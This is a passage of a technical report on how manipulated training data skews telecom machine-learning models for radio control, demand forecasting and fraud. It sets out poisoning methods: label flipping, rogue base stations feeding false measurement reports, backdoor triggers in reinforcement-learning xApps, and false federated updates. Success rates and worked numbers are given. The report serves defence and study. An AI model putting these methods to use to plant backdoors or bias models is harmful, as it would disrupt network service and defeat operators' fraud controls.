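# Model skewing attacks on telecommunications machine learning: how manipulated data biases network, fraud and churn models, and how operators can prevent it

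## What model skewing is and how an operator's models learn

Model skewing is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker plants or alters records that will later be used for training, so that the next version of the model makes errors that benefit the attacker or harm the model's owner. This matters to telecommunications operators because they retrain many models on data that outsiders help to produce, such as signal measurements from phones, traffic volumes, call records, fraud reports and account histories. Operators use these models to help decide which base station serves a phone, where to add capacity, which SIM cards to block and which customers to offer a discount to stay.

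Gmail's spam filter provides the clearest example from the field. It learns in part from users, who can mark a message as spam or "not spam". In *Attacks against machine learning*, an overview based on Google's anti-abuse work, Bursztein (2018) reported that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to skew the filter by marking huge amounts of spam as "not spam". They made at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. They did not have to break into Google's systems, because any Gmail user can mark messages this way. Bursztein does not report how far any of these attempts moved the filter.

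The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), also lists Gmail in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, but its details differ from Bursztein's. NIST dates the campaign to about 2016 and says attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt the classifier. The two accounts may describe separate campaigns; Bursztein's is first-hand. NIST gives only two other documented cases, Microsoft's Tay chatbot and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, and none from telecommunications. In all these cases the attackers started after the model's first release and relied on its owner to keep updating it, as telecom operators also do with their models.

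### What counts as skewing

Bursztein treats skewing as one form of data poisoning, in which attackers corrupt training data. A classifier learns a boundary between good and bad, and skewing means polluting its training data so that the boundary shifts in the attacker's favour. Another form is feedback weaponisation, in which people abuse a reporting or rating system to get good content treated as bad. In 2017, for example, a group of 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings on CNN's app.

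Both attacks apply to telecommunications. A fraudster who gets SIM cards recorded as legitimate is skewing the fraud model. A rival who files false nuisance-call reports against an honest business is weaponising feedback. Those reports can do damage even without retraining if the operator automatically blocks numbers after enough complaints.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community that publishes security guidance, lists model skewing as ML08:2023 in its draft *Machine Learning Security Top 10* (OWASP, 2023). In this attack, the attacker "manipulates the distribution of the training data" to make the model behave in an undesirable way. In OWASP's example, a loan applicant feeds a bank's system false records of high-risk applicants who received loans. The entry describes the result loosely, but it probably means that the retrained model rates risky applicants as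 safe.

The two definitions classify skewing differently. OWASP lists data poisoning separately, as ML02:2023, and defines it in nearly the same words but without "the distribution of", which is a weak basis for two categories. Bursztein's arrangement is cleaner, and OWASP's later guidance, *Development-time threats*, comes close to it. That guidance sorts poisoning into attacks on data, on the development environment and on supplied models, and it classes fake accounts that feed false reviews into training data as data poisoning. Bursztein's definition also requires a shift that favours the attacker, while OWASP's covers any undesirable behaviour.

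Bursztein's wording does not quite fit a traffic forecast, which predicts a number instead of separating good from bad. For an operator's models, it is therefore more useful to define skewing slightly more broadly, as manipulating training or retraining data to move a learned boundary or estimate in a direction the attacker wants.

### The network and its records

The radio access network (RAN) is the part of a mobile network that connects phones to the operator's core systems, and consists mostly of base stations. Traditionally, a single vendor supplied each base station as closed equipment. O-RAN, an architecture that the industry's O-RAN Alliance is standardising, splits the base station into parts with open interfaces between them, so that equipment and software from different suppliers can work together.

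Control software in O-RAN runs on the RAN intelligent controller (RIC), which has two versions, as Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025) describe in *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*. The near-real-time RIC hosts xApps, applications that act within 10 milliseconds to one second, for instance to deal with interference. The non-real-time RIC hosts rApps, which handle tasks that take longer than a second, such as saving energy across many cells. Third parties can write both kinds of app. Older networks also use automation software, called self-organising networks (SON), which configures and tunes base stations from reported data.

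Most of these applications use key performance indicators (KPIs), which are network measurements such as throughput, load or dropped calls. (O-RAN documents often write KPM, for key performance measurement.) Some of the underlying data comes from phones, which send the network measurement reports on the cells they can detect and how strong their signals are. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of O-RAN data, describes how data then moves through the network. Base-station components condense detailed measurements into KPIs over a time window, for one phone, one cell or one slice (a virtual network for a particular kind of service). Longer-term counters, alarms and configuration records go to a central management layer. Because that layer has data from the whole network, operators usually train models there and then install them on whichever component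 will run them. A false value from a phone can therefore be averaged with thousands of true ones and pass through several systems into a training set.

The operator's commercial teams use different records. The basic one is the charging data record, also called a call detail record (CDR), which logs a call, text or data session. It typically holds the numbers involved, the start time, the duration or data volume, and the cell that carried the traffic. Operators collect CDRs for billing, and their fraud and marketing teams reuse them.

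### How a model is built and retrained

SIM boxes are devices that hold many SIM cards and are often used to pass international calls off as cheaper local ones. A model that detects them, for example, typically goes through the following cycle.

1. Collection. The operator gathers the CDRs of several weeks.
2. Features. Engineers turn each SIM's records into a row of numbers, or features: calls per day, the share of calls it makes and receives, how many different numbers it dials, how many cells it uses.
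3. Labels. Each row needs an answer, "fraud" or "legitimate". Investigators supply some of the answers. SIMs about which nobody has raised a question often count as legitimate by default.
4. Training. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible on average.
5. Release. Engineers test the new model on rows that they held back from training, and if the score is good enough it replaces the old one.
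6. Decisions. The model scores live SIMs. Above some threshold the operator blocks the card or sends the case to an investigator.
7. New data. A blocked SIM stops producing records, an unblocked one carries on, and fraudsters change their habits. All of this flows into the next round of collection.

The last step closes a feedback loop, a cycle in which a model's decisions, or people's reactions to them, become its later training data. If the model misses a SIM box, nobody investigates it, so it keeps the default label "legitimate" and the next model trains on that label as if it were correct. The loop can reinforce accidental mistakes this way, and it will also reinforce mistakes that somebody planted.

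Operators need to retrain their models because tariffs, handsets and fraud methods change, and a model that was never retrained would become less accurate. Never retraining would prevent skewing, but in practice an operator can only choose how to retrain. Other kinds of model go through the same seven steps with different data.

| Model | Typical inputs | Label or target | What the operator does with the output |
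|---|---|---|---|
| Radio control | KPIs and measurement reports: signal strength, cell load, throughput | A category such as "interference present", or the KPI that follows an action | Moves phones between cells, adjusts power, assigns radio resources |
| Demand forecasting | Past traffic per cell, time of day, calendar, local events | The traffic the cell later carries | Plans capacity, puts idle equipment to sleep |
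| Fraud detection | CDR features, account and payment details | Investigators' verdicts, customer reports, unpaid bills | Blocks, limits or investigates SIMs and accounts |
| Churn prediction (which customers will leave) | Usage, bills, complaints, contract age | Whether the customer left within a set period | Makes retention offers |

The label column matters most for skewing because labels are produced in very different ways. People judge whether an account is fraudulent, and someone who can influence that judgement can attempt label flipping, which means giving training examples the wrong label. The Gmail spammers attempted this. NIST calls it a simple strategy that needs no inside knowledge of the model, though it may take a large percentage of false examples to degrade a whole model.

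Nobody judges the answer in a forecast. The traffic that arrives is the answer, and an attacker who generates real traffic changes it without falsifying a single record. This resembles what NIST describes as clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker controls the examples while some outside process assigns the labels. NIST regards that as a realistic assumption. It certainly fits telecommunications, where a customer controls a phone's behaviour but has no access to the operator's database. (Who can reach which source is a question in its own right.)

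In radio control, many xApps use deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards by trial and error instead of from labelled examples. If engineers compute the reward from KPIs, a false KPI also makes a bad action look good.

### Evasion, backdoors, tampering and drift

An operator's model can make bad decisions for reasons unrelated to skewed data. It helps to distinguish the causes because their remedies differ.

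In an evasion attack, the attacker feeds misleading inputs to a trained model and leaves its training data alone. Gajjar and colleagues built such an attack against an interference-classifying xApp on an over-the-air LTE/5G testbed and a power-saving rApp on an emulator. They assumed an intruder inside the RIC's data systems who could observe a model's inputs and outputs, train an imitation of it, and use the imitation to find small changes to the telemetry that would cause wrong decisions. An xApp leaves too little time to craft a change for every input, so they also prepared a single change that works across many. The attack worked as well as methods that assume full knowledge of the model, and it still worked against two prominent defences. It did not alter the model, so decisions return to normal when the altered telemetry is removed. The evasion inputs become poisoned data only if the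 operator stores them and later trains on them.

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its input, and then it gives the response the attacker planned. Skewing needs no trigger because it causes errors on ordinary inputs. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only kind in the literature that need control of both the training data and the later inputs. The telecommunications example is a backdoor in an xApp that an operator buys ready-made. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) reports that training a high-performing reinforcement-learning xApp costs more than individual operators can sustain, so vendors and open repositories distribute pretrained ones. An operator that installs one also gets any behavior its maker trained into it, including a backdoor.

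Someone with access to the stored model can change it directly, without manipulating the training data. RAND's *Model Manipulation* covers attackers who alter or replace a pretrained model and embed malicious functions in its weights (the numbers that training sets), its architecture or its configuration. For the RIC, *Quantum-Based Solutions for Security Enhancement in Open Radio Access Networks* (2026) describes an insider who changes a model's logic so that it produces false output. Data poisoning applies to every kind of learning, including deep networks, as NIST notes, so *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026) oversimplifies when it ties altered training samples to traditional algorithms and altered model files to deep learning. Comparing a model file with a stored fingerprint will expose tampering with the file but won't detect a skewed model, because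 the skewed file is exactly the one that the operator's own training produced.

Drift is a change over time in the data or in what they imply, and it may involve no attacker. A new housing estate raises evening traffic in the nearest cell. A tariff with unlimited calls makes some honest customers' records look more like a SIM box's. A good model should adapt to such changes, but the retraining this requires also gives an attacker a chance to influence the model. NIST describes the same problem in industrial plants, where engineers retrain attack detectors to keep up with drift in the plant's signals. An attacker who imitates corrupted sensors during retraining can leave the detector unable to recognize the real attack later.

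### How a small share of false data moves a model

A short formula describes the data after an attack:

P′ = (1 − e)P + eQ

P is the distribution of honest records, meaning how often each kind of record occurs, and Q is the distribution of the attacker's records. The operator trains on P′, a mixture of the two. The poisoning rate e is the share of training records that the attacker controls, so if e = 0.02, two records in every hundred come from Q.

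The mean of a mixture is the weighted mean of its parts, so

mean(P′) = (1 − e) × mean(P) + e × mean(Q) = mean(P) + e × (mean(Q) − mean(P)).

If an attacker controls a fraction e of the records, the average shifts by e times the difference between the mean of the attacker's records and the mean of the legitimate ones. For example, if legitimate phones in a district use 2 gigabytes a day on average, and 2% of the records come from attacker-controlled devices that use 10 gigabytes, the average becomes 2 + 0.02 × 8 = 2.16 gigabytes, an overestimate of 8%. An attacker can get the same shift from fewer records with more extreme values, or from more records that look less unusual.

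The rate e counts records, not devices or people. If 1% of devices each produce ten times as many records as a normal device, they supply about 9% of the data. Concentrating records in one cell has an even larger effect. In a network of 1,000 equally busy cells, an attacker with 0.1% of all records can supply about half of one cell's data by placing them all there. NIST describes a related method, subpopulation poisoning, which targets a group of similar cases. It requires little knowledge of the model, and the number of false records it needs grows with the size of the group, not with the size of the dataset.

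Why does the model go along with this? Training looks for whatever setting gives the lowest average error on the data supplied, and that average splits in the same proportions as the data:

error on P′ = (1 − e) × error on P + e × error on Q.

Nothing in this sum marks the second term as hostile. The simplest possible model is a single forecast chosen to minimise average squared error. On honest data alone, the best forecast is mean(P). If D is the gap mean(Q) − mean(P), moving the forecast a distance d towards the attacker's mean raises the error on honest records by d² and lowers the error on the attacker's records by 2dD − d². When d is small and D is large, the rise is tiny and the fall is much larger. Weighting the two changes by 1 − e and e gives a net change of d² − 2edD, which is lowest at d = eD. The best forecast on the mixture therefore moves by exactly e times the gap between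 the means, just as the average did. More complicated models do not follow the formula so exactly, but they are vulnerable for the same reason. A small move away from the honest optimum barely raises the error on honest records, so even a weak, consistent pull from the attacker's records will shift the model.

Classification works in much the same way, except that the effect depends on the attacker's share of similar cases. If 180 of 300 SIMs with nearly the same calling pattern are fraudulent, a model that estimates probabilities will learn that this pattern means fraud 60% of the time. An operator that blocks everything above 50% will then block all 300. If an attacker adds 61 records with the same pattern and the label "legitimate", the fraud share drops to 180 out of 361, just under 50%, and the whole group passes. Those 61 records are about 0.006% of a training set of a million, so a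 tiny overall poisoning rate does not prove that a model is safe. Real models pool information across neighbouring patterns, so the number of records needed could be higher or lower.

Retraining can then preserve the error. New SIM boxes with that calling pattern go unblocked and most receive the default label, so the operator's own process now produces the false examples that the attacker had to plant the first time.

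The usual test before release may show nothing wrong. Engineers commonly hold back a random part of the collected data for testing, and a random part of P′ contains the same share of the attacker's records as the rest. A model that has learned the shift will therefore score well on the test. NIST notes that attacks that degrade a whole model usually show up in standard accuracy figures, but an error confined to 361 records in a million barely changes those figures. Bursztein therefore advises building a "golden dataset", a curated set of attacks and normal cases that every new classifier must get right before launch.

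## How false radio measurements mislead network control

Self-organising networks (SON) arrived with 4G, and their software relies mostly on information that phones send. In *LTE Network Automation under Threat*, Shaik and Borgaonkar (2018) showed how an outsider can corrupt that information without tampering with a phone or breaking encryption. They set up a rogue base station, a transmitter that broadcasts the identity of a real cell. Phones cannot check whether a broadcast identity is genuine, so they measured the rogue station's signal like any other and listed it in their measurement reports, which they sent to the real network over an authenticated, encrypted channel.

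The encryption protected the report on its way to the network, as designed, but it could not show that the cell named in the report was really there. The SON software acted on the false identity without further checks.

When the rogue base station used the identities of several cells, legitimate base stations tried to add these supposed new neighbours, which loaded the links between base stations with useless signalling. A copied identity could also cause an outage, because neighbouring cells should not share a short identity number and a base station that detected a clash restarted to resolve it. The restart could take 7 to 8 minutes, depending on the equipment. Meanwhile, phones had to use other 4G cells or fall back to 2G or 3G.

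The remaining effect was to make a healthy base station appear faulty. Phones tried to move their connections to a rogue base station that had copied the identity of a real neighbouring cell. The rogue lacked the security keys to accept them, so the handovers failed, and the phones filed failure reports naming the real cell. After enough reports, the SON software classed that cell's base station as faulty and started a repair procedure, which in some cases disconnected the base station from the live network.

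The hardware cost about $300. Shaik and Borgaonkar ran their active attacks on test devices inside a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio waves, and only listened on the live network, with the operator's permission. Because they tested the active attacks only in the laboratory, their statement that an attack could shut down service across 2 square kilometres of a city looks like an estimate. The mobile industry body GSMA, two equipment vendors and two leading European operators acknowledged the weaknesses.

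A jammer disrupts a network only while it transmits, but the effects of false reports last longer because self-organizing network (SON) software adjusts the network using statistics gathered over a period. Shaik and Borgaonkar could get a legitimate base station blamed within two minutes, and the damage continued after they switched off the rogue base station.

### From fixed rules to trained models

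The automation in these tests followed rules under which an identity clash triggered a restart and many failure reports triggered a repair. No trained model learned from the false data, so the attack was a forerunner of model skewing rather than a case of it.

The false data came from honest customers' phones, so an operator cannot solve the problem by blocking malicious devices. The main lesson here still applies to trained models, because false measurements in the phones' reports can reach a model through the KPIs it trains on.

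A rule-based system can recover once the false reports drop out of its statistics, but a model trained on them keeps the error until someone retrains it on better data. Engineers can also read a rule to see why a base station restarted, which is much harder with a neural network. A trained model may be safer in one respect, though. The restart rule reacted to a single clash, whereas a model that averages over weeks of records will barely change unless the attacker supplies a steady share of them.

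### How 3GPP took up "SON poisoning"

3GPP, the organisation that writes the technical standards for mobile networks, began examining the problem for 5G in September 2018. Its *Study on 5G security enhancements against False Base Stations (FBS)* (2023) lists "protection against SON poisoning attempts" as one of seven key issues. According to the study, an attacker could build a phone that sends made-up measurement reports, or could surround legitimate phones with false signals so that they report what the attacker wants. The study also repeats, almost word for word, a scenario from the technology company NEC's *Updating Key issue #4 for Protection against SON poisoning attempts* (2019), in which a false base station copies the identity of a real one nearby.

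3GPP considered the threat modest. It argued that such attacks stay local, would be very expensive to scale up, and succeed only where a network "blindly uses" the reports. It said a proper SON implementation accounts for false information and suffers little or no harm, while a poor one risks signalling floods and cell outages. Shaik and Borgaonkar had mainly blamed the specifications rather than particular products, which would mean that every phone following the standard is exposed.

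Both positions are partly right. The standard gives phones no way to authenticate what a cell broadcasts, and no single supplier can change that. But suppliers can design networks to react less drastically to a suspicious report. 3GPP offers no test results for its "proper" implementations, and Shaik and Borgaonkar did not name the base stations they tested, so an operator cannot tell from either source whether its own equipment is a proper implementation.

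The study collected 27 candidate solutions, but its table matches none of them to SON poisoning, and its full conclusion on the issue is "This key issue is not concluded." The one solution that 3GPP chose as a basis for new standards protects a message that a phone sends to resume a paused connection, not measurement reports. 3GPP also reached no conclusion on a variant described in the study, in which an attacker relays the signal of a distant base station so that phones report a cell that is nowhere near them.

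Some of the other candidates would help indirectly, because they let a phone verify a cell's broadcasts. Park, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *An Enhanced Group Key-Based Security Protocol to Protect 5G SON Against FBS*, applied this idea to SON. Before a phone sends a measurement report, it has a new network function check the broadcasts it has received, and it leaves out any cell that fails. They evaluated the protocol with formal verification and compared its computing overhead with that of the alternatives, which was higher. The check protects legitimate phones from a rogue cell, but it would not stop a phone that an attacker has built to send invented measurements.

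For that case, an informative annex to the 5G security specification, 3GPP's *E.2 Examples of using measurement reports*, suggests comparing reports from several phones. Following the annex is optional, and the comparison won't help if a rogue cell has misled all the phones.

It is unclear whether 3GPP's later work on 5G or 6G has resolved the issue. In 2026, operators should therefore not rely on the standard to prevent SON poisoning, and should ask suppliers how their software handles false reports.

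### Poisoning an xApp during training

In O-RAN, trained models make some of the decisions that SON made by rule. Researchers have attacked these models in several ways, and they use "poisoning" for more than one kind of attack. *KPI Poisoning* (Alimohammadi, Chatzimiltis et al., 2025) uses it for an attack on near-real-time control loops, in which xApps make decisions from live data. *How to Poison an xApp* (Lacava, Maxenti et al., 2025) uses it in the stricter sense of altering the data from which an xApp learns.

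Lacava and colleagues' xApp used deep reinforcement learning to divide a cell's radio capacity, 50 resource blocks, among three slices. Its reward increased as it came closer to giving users the capacity they requested. The training data covered 73 hours of KPIs from seven base stations in Colosseum, a large wireless network emulator, and contained about 35.5 million observations after cleaning. The researchers assumed a powerful attacker with full access to the model, such as a supplier that trains the xApp for others.

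The attacker created a trigger by writing chosen values into certain KPIs in a small share of the observations. The attacker also changed the rewards so that the xApp learned to give the mobile broadband slice the smallest available allocation, three blocks, when the trigger appeared. The researchers compared two existing attack methods. TrojDRL changes the reward by a fixed amount, while SleeperNets adjusts the change after each training episode, using data from the whole episode. An attack succeeds if the xApp takes the attacker's chosen action when the trigger appears.

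| Share of observations the attacker tried to poison | Success with TrojDRL | Success with SleeperNets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.6% | 3% |
| 1% | 0.3–0.5% | 90–91% |
| 10% | 0.4% | 91–92% |
| 25% | 0.3–0.4% | 1–2% |

The jump between 0.5% and 1% and the collapse at 25% are both striking. Lacava and colleagues were not sure what caused the collapse. The model may have learned to ignore the altered KPIs because they no longer fitted the rewards. Or it may have begun to choose the attacker's action all the time, with or without the trigger, and become too poor to deploy. If the second explanation is right, an ordinary performance test would catch the heavily poisoned model but could easily miss the one with 1% poisoning.

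The ranges in the table cover two kinds of trigger. The first used two KPIs with values inside their normal ranges, and the second used three KPIs with impossible negative values. A check that rejects impossible values would stop only the second kind, and the first worked about as well.

Lacava and colleagues then ran a poisoned xApp on a live network in the emulator, with a base station serving one phone. They switched the trigger on about 21 seconds into the run. The phone's allocation fell from around 30 blocks to 3 and its download speed fell by 87% on average, with occasional recoveries because about one trigger in ten failed. The paper's headline figure of an 87% loss of network performance refers to this one phone.

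This attack changed both the training data and the rewards, and it needed false live KPIs to trigger it, so it is a backdoor rather than a case of skewing. It shows that an attacker who controls 1% of the observations can teach a radio controller a harmful response. An attacker who can only send false measurements might not be able to do the same, because they would not control the rewards directly.

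The researchers described a weaker attacker, who can alter the KPIs but has no access to the model, and left testing this case in practice to future work. They thought such an attack unlikely because O-RAN requires models to be trained before deployment and allows online training only for fine-tuning. That is a good argument for models that learn while they run, but it is less convincing for an operator that collects KPIs for a month and then retrains offline, since false measurements can get into that dataset too.

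Riggio (2026) includes supply-chain and onboarding weaknesses among four main threats from third-party rApps, and finds critical gaps in the O-RAN Alliance's security specifications. Admission checks establish who signed an app and whether anyone has tampered with the package. According to Gajjar and colleagues, most RICs do not monitor how the app behaves once it is admitted, so code that lies dormant during the checks can become active later.

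### Falsifying the live data

In *Alteración de datos E2E*, a 2024 paper for a Spanish radio science symposium, Luo-Chen, Segura and colleagues at the University of Málaga studied both kinds of attack in one end-to-end scenario. They altered the training data in a poisoning attack and the test data in an evasion attack, and looked at the direct effect on users' experience of the service. This is the right comparison for operators, who care more about their customers' service than about a model's accuracy score. The published abstract gives no figures, so it does not show which attack does more harm.

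In *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested an attack that changed only live inputs. They built an xApp that detects whether a jammer is interfering with phones' transmissions. If it finds no interference, the base station uses its fastest transmission format; otherwise, the base station adapts the format to the conditions. The xApp reads its data from a database in the RIC that it shares with other xApps. The researchers added a malicious xApp that could rewrite the records there, and they assumed that the attacker knew every detail of the model.

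They tested two versions of the detector on an over-the-air 4G/5G testbed. One classified spectrograms, which are images of signal strength across time and frequency, and the other used four KPIs, including throughput and error rate. At its strongest setting, the attack cut the spectrogram version's accuracy from 98% to 0% and the KPI version's from 97.9% to 3.7%. The detector classified jammed signals as clean, so the base station selected the wrong format, which reduced throughput and increased errors.

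The malicious xApp had to alter the newest record before the detector read it, so speed mattered as well as accuracy. A simple one-step method reduced throughput slightly more than a refined five-step method, which the researchers attributed to the extra time the refined method took.

Their defence was distillation, in which engineers train one model and then use its probabilities, for example "80% likely to be interference", along with the plain labels to train a second model of the same size. Small changes to the input are less likely to flip the second model's decision. Distillation brought accuracy under attack back up to 96% for spectrograms and 98.3% for KPIs. Adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training set, helped the KPI version somewhat and the spectrogram version very little.

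These recovery figures apply to the two attack methods that Chiejina and colleagues tried. The later attack by Gajjar and colleagues worked against both distillation and adversarial training. An operator should therefore not rely on distillation alone and should also restrict who can write to the database. Gajjar and colleagues point out that tampering is trivial when an app that only needs to read telemetry also has permission to write it.

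Distillation is also the wrong remedy for skewing. Chiejina and colleagues left the training data untouched, so the second model could learn correct answers from the first. If the first model had been trained on false records, the second would probably learn its errors. If the operator also trains on records from the shared database, false measurements stored there to mislead a running model can skew training too.

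### An illustration: from false load figures to a congested cell

The following example uses invented numbers and does not describe a known attack. Two cells serve the same district. A coverage cell reaches every street but can carry only 150 megabits per second, and a capacity cell can carry 500. The operator retrains an energy-saving rApp once a month. The rApp estimates the capacity cell's average load for each hour of the day and switches the cell off in any hour when the estimate is below 20%. That limit is sensible because the coverage cell carries 50 megabits per second of its own traffic at 9 p.m., which leaves room for another 100, or 20% of the capacity cell's maximum.

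The capacity cell's true load at that hour is 30%, so it should stay on. Suppose a malicious rApp with write access to the stored KPIs changes half of the cell's load records for that hour to 5%. The average drops to 17.5%, and the retrained model switches the cell off every night at 9. Its 150 megabits per second of traffic then moves to the coverage cell, where total demand reaches 200 megabits per second against a capacity of 150, so a quarter of the demand goes unserved.

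The attacker needs to change only a few records to do this. With one load record every 15 minutes, the four weeks of training data contain 112 records for that cell and hour, and the attacker changes 56 of them. In a network of 1,000 cells, that is about 0.002% of all load records. The attacker has to change a large share of the records for that cell and hour because the true load is well above the limit. Changing up to 40% of them would have left the cell on.

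The error can then sustain itself. A cell that is switched off carries no traffic, and if the operator's system stores that as a load of zero instead of as missing data, the model will learn in the next round of training that the cell is hardly needed at 9 p.m. The coverage cell's KPIs show the congestion and could correct the mistake, but the rApp in this example doesn't use them.

An experiment supports the last part of the chain. On a network emulator, Gajjar and colleagues misled a power-saving rApp into switching off two capacity cells. Phones moved to the coverage cells and overloaded them, and download speeds dropped significantly. The attack falsified live inputs, so the experiment did not test whether retraining on false records could lead to the same decision.

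False figures that overstate the load would waste power. If the true load is 10% and the attacker changes a quarter of the records to 60%, the average rises to 22.5% and the cell stays on for an hour when it could have slept. Customers would notice nothing, so this error could last longer than one that causes congestion. An attacker without access to the records could try to achieve the same result by sending real traffic through the cell.

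## How fake traffic and fake base stations distort demand forecasts

A demand forecast estimates how much traffic a cell will carry in the next hour, day or year. Operators use long-range forecasts to decide where to build capacity, and short-range ones to decide which cells to put in sleep mode and how much radio capacity to reserve for each network slice. An attacker can distort a forecast by generating real traffic, by altering stored traffic records or, where base stations train the model jointly, by sending the server a false model. Researchers have tested attacks using altered records and false models, but there seems to be no published test of an attack that generates real traffic.

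If a forecast is too high, the operator buys equipment it does not need, keeps a cell awake unnecessarily, or reserves too much capacity for one slice and leaves too little for other customers. If it is too low, customers suffer congestion and the operator may break its service agreement for a slice. The two errors rarely do equal harm. When the operator is deciding whether a cell can sleep, a forecast that is too low usually does more harm, as in the earlier example of the congested cell. When it is deciding whether to build a new mast, a forecast that is too high may be the more expensive error.

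Operators can allow for unequal costs by using a standard result from inventory planning. Suppose each Mbit/s of missing capacity costs u on a day when demand exceeds the plan, and each idle Mbit/s costs o on any other day. If the plan is sufficient on a share F of days, adding a little more capacity is worthwhile as long as (1 − F) × u is greater than F × o, which holds until F reaches u / (u + o). If a shortage costs 19 times as much as idle capacity, this share is 19/20, and the operator should plan for the 95th percentile, the level that demand stays within on 95% of days.

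### Ten days of extra traffic

Suppose a cell's busy-hour demand is 100 Mbit/s on each of 50 training days, and an attacker's devices add 30 Mbit/s on ten of them. The mean rises to (40 × 100 + 10 × 130) / 50 = 106 Mbit/s, while the median stays at 100 Mbit/s. The 95th percentile, taken here as the 48th of the 50 values in rising order, rises to 130 Mbit/s.

| Statistic | Before the attack | After the attack | Days the attacker must affect to move it |
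|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100 | 106 | 1 |
| Median | 100 | 100 | 25 |
| 95th percentile | 100 | 130 | 3 |

The attack therefore makes a planner overestimate demand by 6% if they use the mean, but by 30% if they use the 95th percentile. Three days of extra traffic would have been enough to cause the larger error. Adding 30 Mbit/s for an hour takes 13.5 gigabytes, which one phone with a good signal could download. Distorting the plan for a whole region would take devices in many cells, so the cost depends on how many SIMs the attacker can run. SIM boxes already add real calls to nearby cells, though their owners run them to make cheap calls, not to distort forecasts.

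A cell built for median demand would be too small on about half of all days. The planner can instead keep the high percentile and look closely at the few days that determine it, including how many phones produced the traffic. A football match brings thousands of phones to a cell, whereas an attack of this size might come from one or two.

Pushing a high percentile down is harder. Generating traffic can only raise demand, so the attacker would have to falsify records or keep phones off the cell. Even setting a random 20% of days to zero has little effect. The busiest 5% of all days become the busiest 6.25% of the unaltered days, so the plan falls only from the 95th to the 93.75th percentile of true demand. An attacker who could identify and erase the busiest days would do more damage.

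### Altered records in a central forecast

In central training, base stations send their traffic data to one server. This approach is widely used, according to *Breaking Boundaries* (Ilbert, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). In *Poisoning Attacks on Deep Learning based Wireless Traffic Prediction*, Zheng and Li (2022) tested what happens when some stations send false data.

The experiments used real traffic data that Telecom Italia had published for Milan and Trentino, divided into a grid of small areas, and treated each area as one base station. They included 100 stations from each region, 20 of them malicious. A malicious station could change its own past records by up to 20% of the range between its lowest and highest traffic, but had no information about the other stations' data. The forecaster was an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences.

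For internet traffic in Milan, the attack raised the mean squared error on the final week from 0.108 to 0.368. The error rose from 0.065 to 0.162 for calls and from 0.317 to 0.580 for text messages. The attackers did not need to know which kind of network the operator used, since false records prepared on a different kind still raised the error for internet traffic to 0.279.

Zheng and Li's best defence was to discard the training samples in which traffic jumped most from one hour to the next. It brought the error for Milan internet traffic down to 0.137. But they set the share of samples to discard equal to the share of malicious stations, which a real operator would not know. For Trentino call data, the method raised the error from 1.14 to 1.54. It may have removed genuine peaks.

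Ordinary traffic is so irregular that manipulation is hard to spot. Ilbert and colleagues trained a detector on Milan call data, and it flagged 39% of untouched sequences as manipulated. They call their attack poisoning, but it is evasion because it altered the inputs of an already trained forecaster. Researchers at IMDEA Networks (*IEEE INFOCOM 2023*, 2023) also used evasion. They applied explanation techniques to find the base stations with the most influence on a forecast, then misled the forecaster through those stations' data. An operator could use the same techniques to decide which stations' data to guard most closely.

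Zheng and Li's results have two limits for an operator. Their attackers control a base station's stored records, which a customer with a phone does not. They also tried to make the forecasts wrong in any direction, which is poisoning but not skewing, so an operator cannot tell from the error figures whether it would have built too much or too little.

There is little research on this subject. *On Poisoning Attacks and Defenses for LSTM Time Series Prediction Models* (Chen, Hung and colleagues, 2024) notes that few studies of attacks on LSTMs deal with forecasting. An experiment with real traffic would need phones that generate the traffic, an operator that records it correctly, and a central model that trains on those records. The ten-day example is plausible but will remain untested until someone runs such an experiment.

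### How base stations train a forecast together

In federated learning, base stations train a shared model without sending their traffic records to the server. Each round has four steps.

1. The server sends the current model to the base stations.
2. Each station trains the model further on its own traffic.
3. The station sends back the changed model, or just the changes.
4. The server combines what it receives into a new shared model.

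This keeps sensitive records local and saves the cost of moving them. However, the server has no access to the data behind an update, and a malicious participant can skip the training and send arbitrary numbers.

Sending false model updates gives an attacker far more power than altering records does. When Zheng and Li let the same number of malicious stations send false updates to a server that averaged them, the forecast error for Milan internet traffic rose from 0.11 to 35 million. Even one malicious station could ruin the model by multiplying its update by a large enough number.

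There is some evidence that false updates can harm the network itself as well as the forecast. *Intelligent Attacks and Defense Methods in Federated Learning-enabled Energy-Efficient Wireless Networks* (2025) describes two model-poisoning attacks on a federated system that decides when cells sleep. The attacks lowered both throughput and energy efficiency.

Researchers have proposed several ways of combining updates that limit the influence of any one participant:

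- **Median.** For each of the model's parameters, the server takes the middle value. Extreme values have no more influence than moderate ones on the same side.
- **Trimmed mean.** The server discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest.
- **Krum.** The server measures how far each update is from the others and keeps the one with the smallest total distance. A lone outlier cannot win.
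- **FLTrust.** The server trains on a small trusted dataset of its own and gives more weight to updates that point in a similar direction.

### The fake base station study

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based Wireless Traffic Prediction*, tested these rules against an attack they call fake traffic injection. They used the Milan internet data and 100 randomly chosen base stations, with fake participants making up 20%. The fake stations had access only to the initial model and the current shared model, and had no traffic data or information about how the server combined updates.

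The attacker chooses a base model, such as the untrained starting model, and tries to drag the shared model towards it. In each round, each fake station calculates the difference between the two models and reports a model that lies in the direction of the base model but about ten times as far away. If the server simply averages the updates and 20% of participants are fake, the shared model moves twice the distance to the base model and lands equally far away on the other side. With a slightly larger multiplier, the swings grow every round.

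Zhang and colleagues measured the mean absolute error, the average size of a forecasting mistake, and reported anything above 100 as 100.

| How the server combines updates | Error without an attack | Error with 20% fake stations |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.211 | 100 (cap) |
| Median | 0.211 | 100 (cap) |
| Trimmed mean | 0.211 | 100 (cap) |
| Krum | 0.221 | 100 (cap) |
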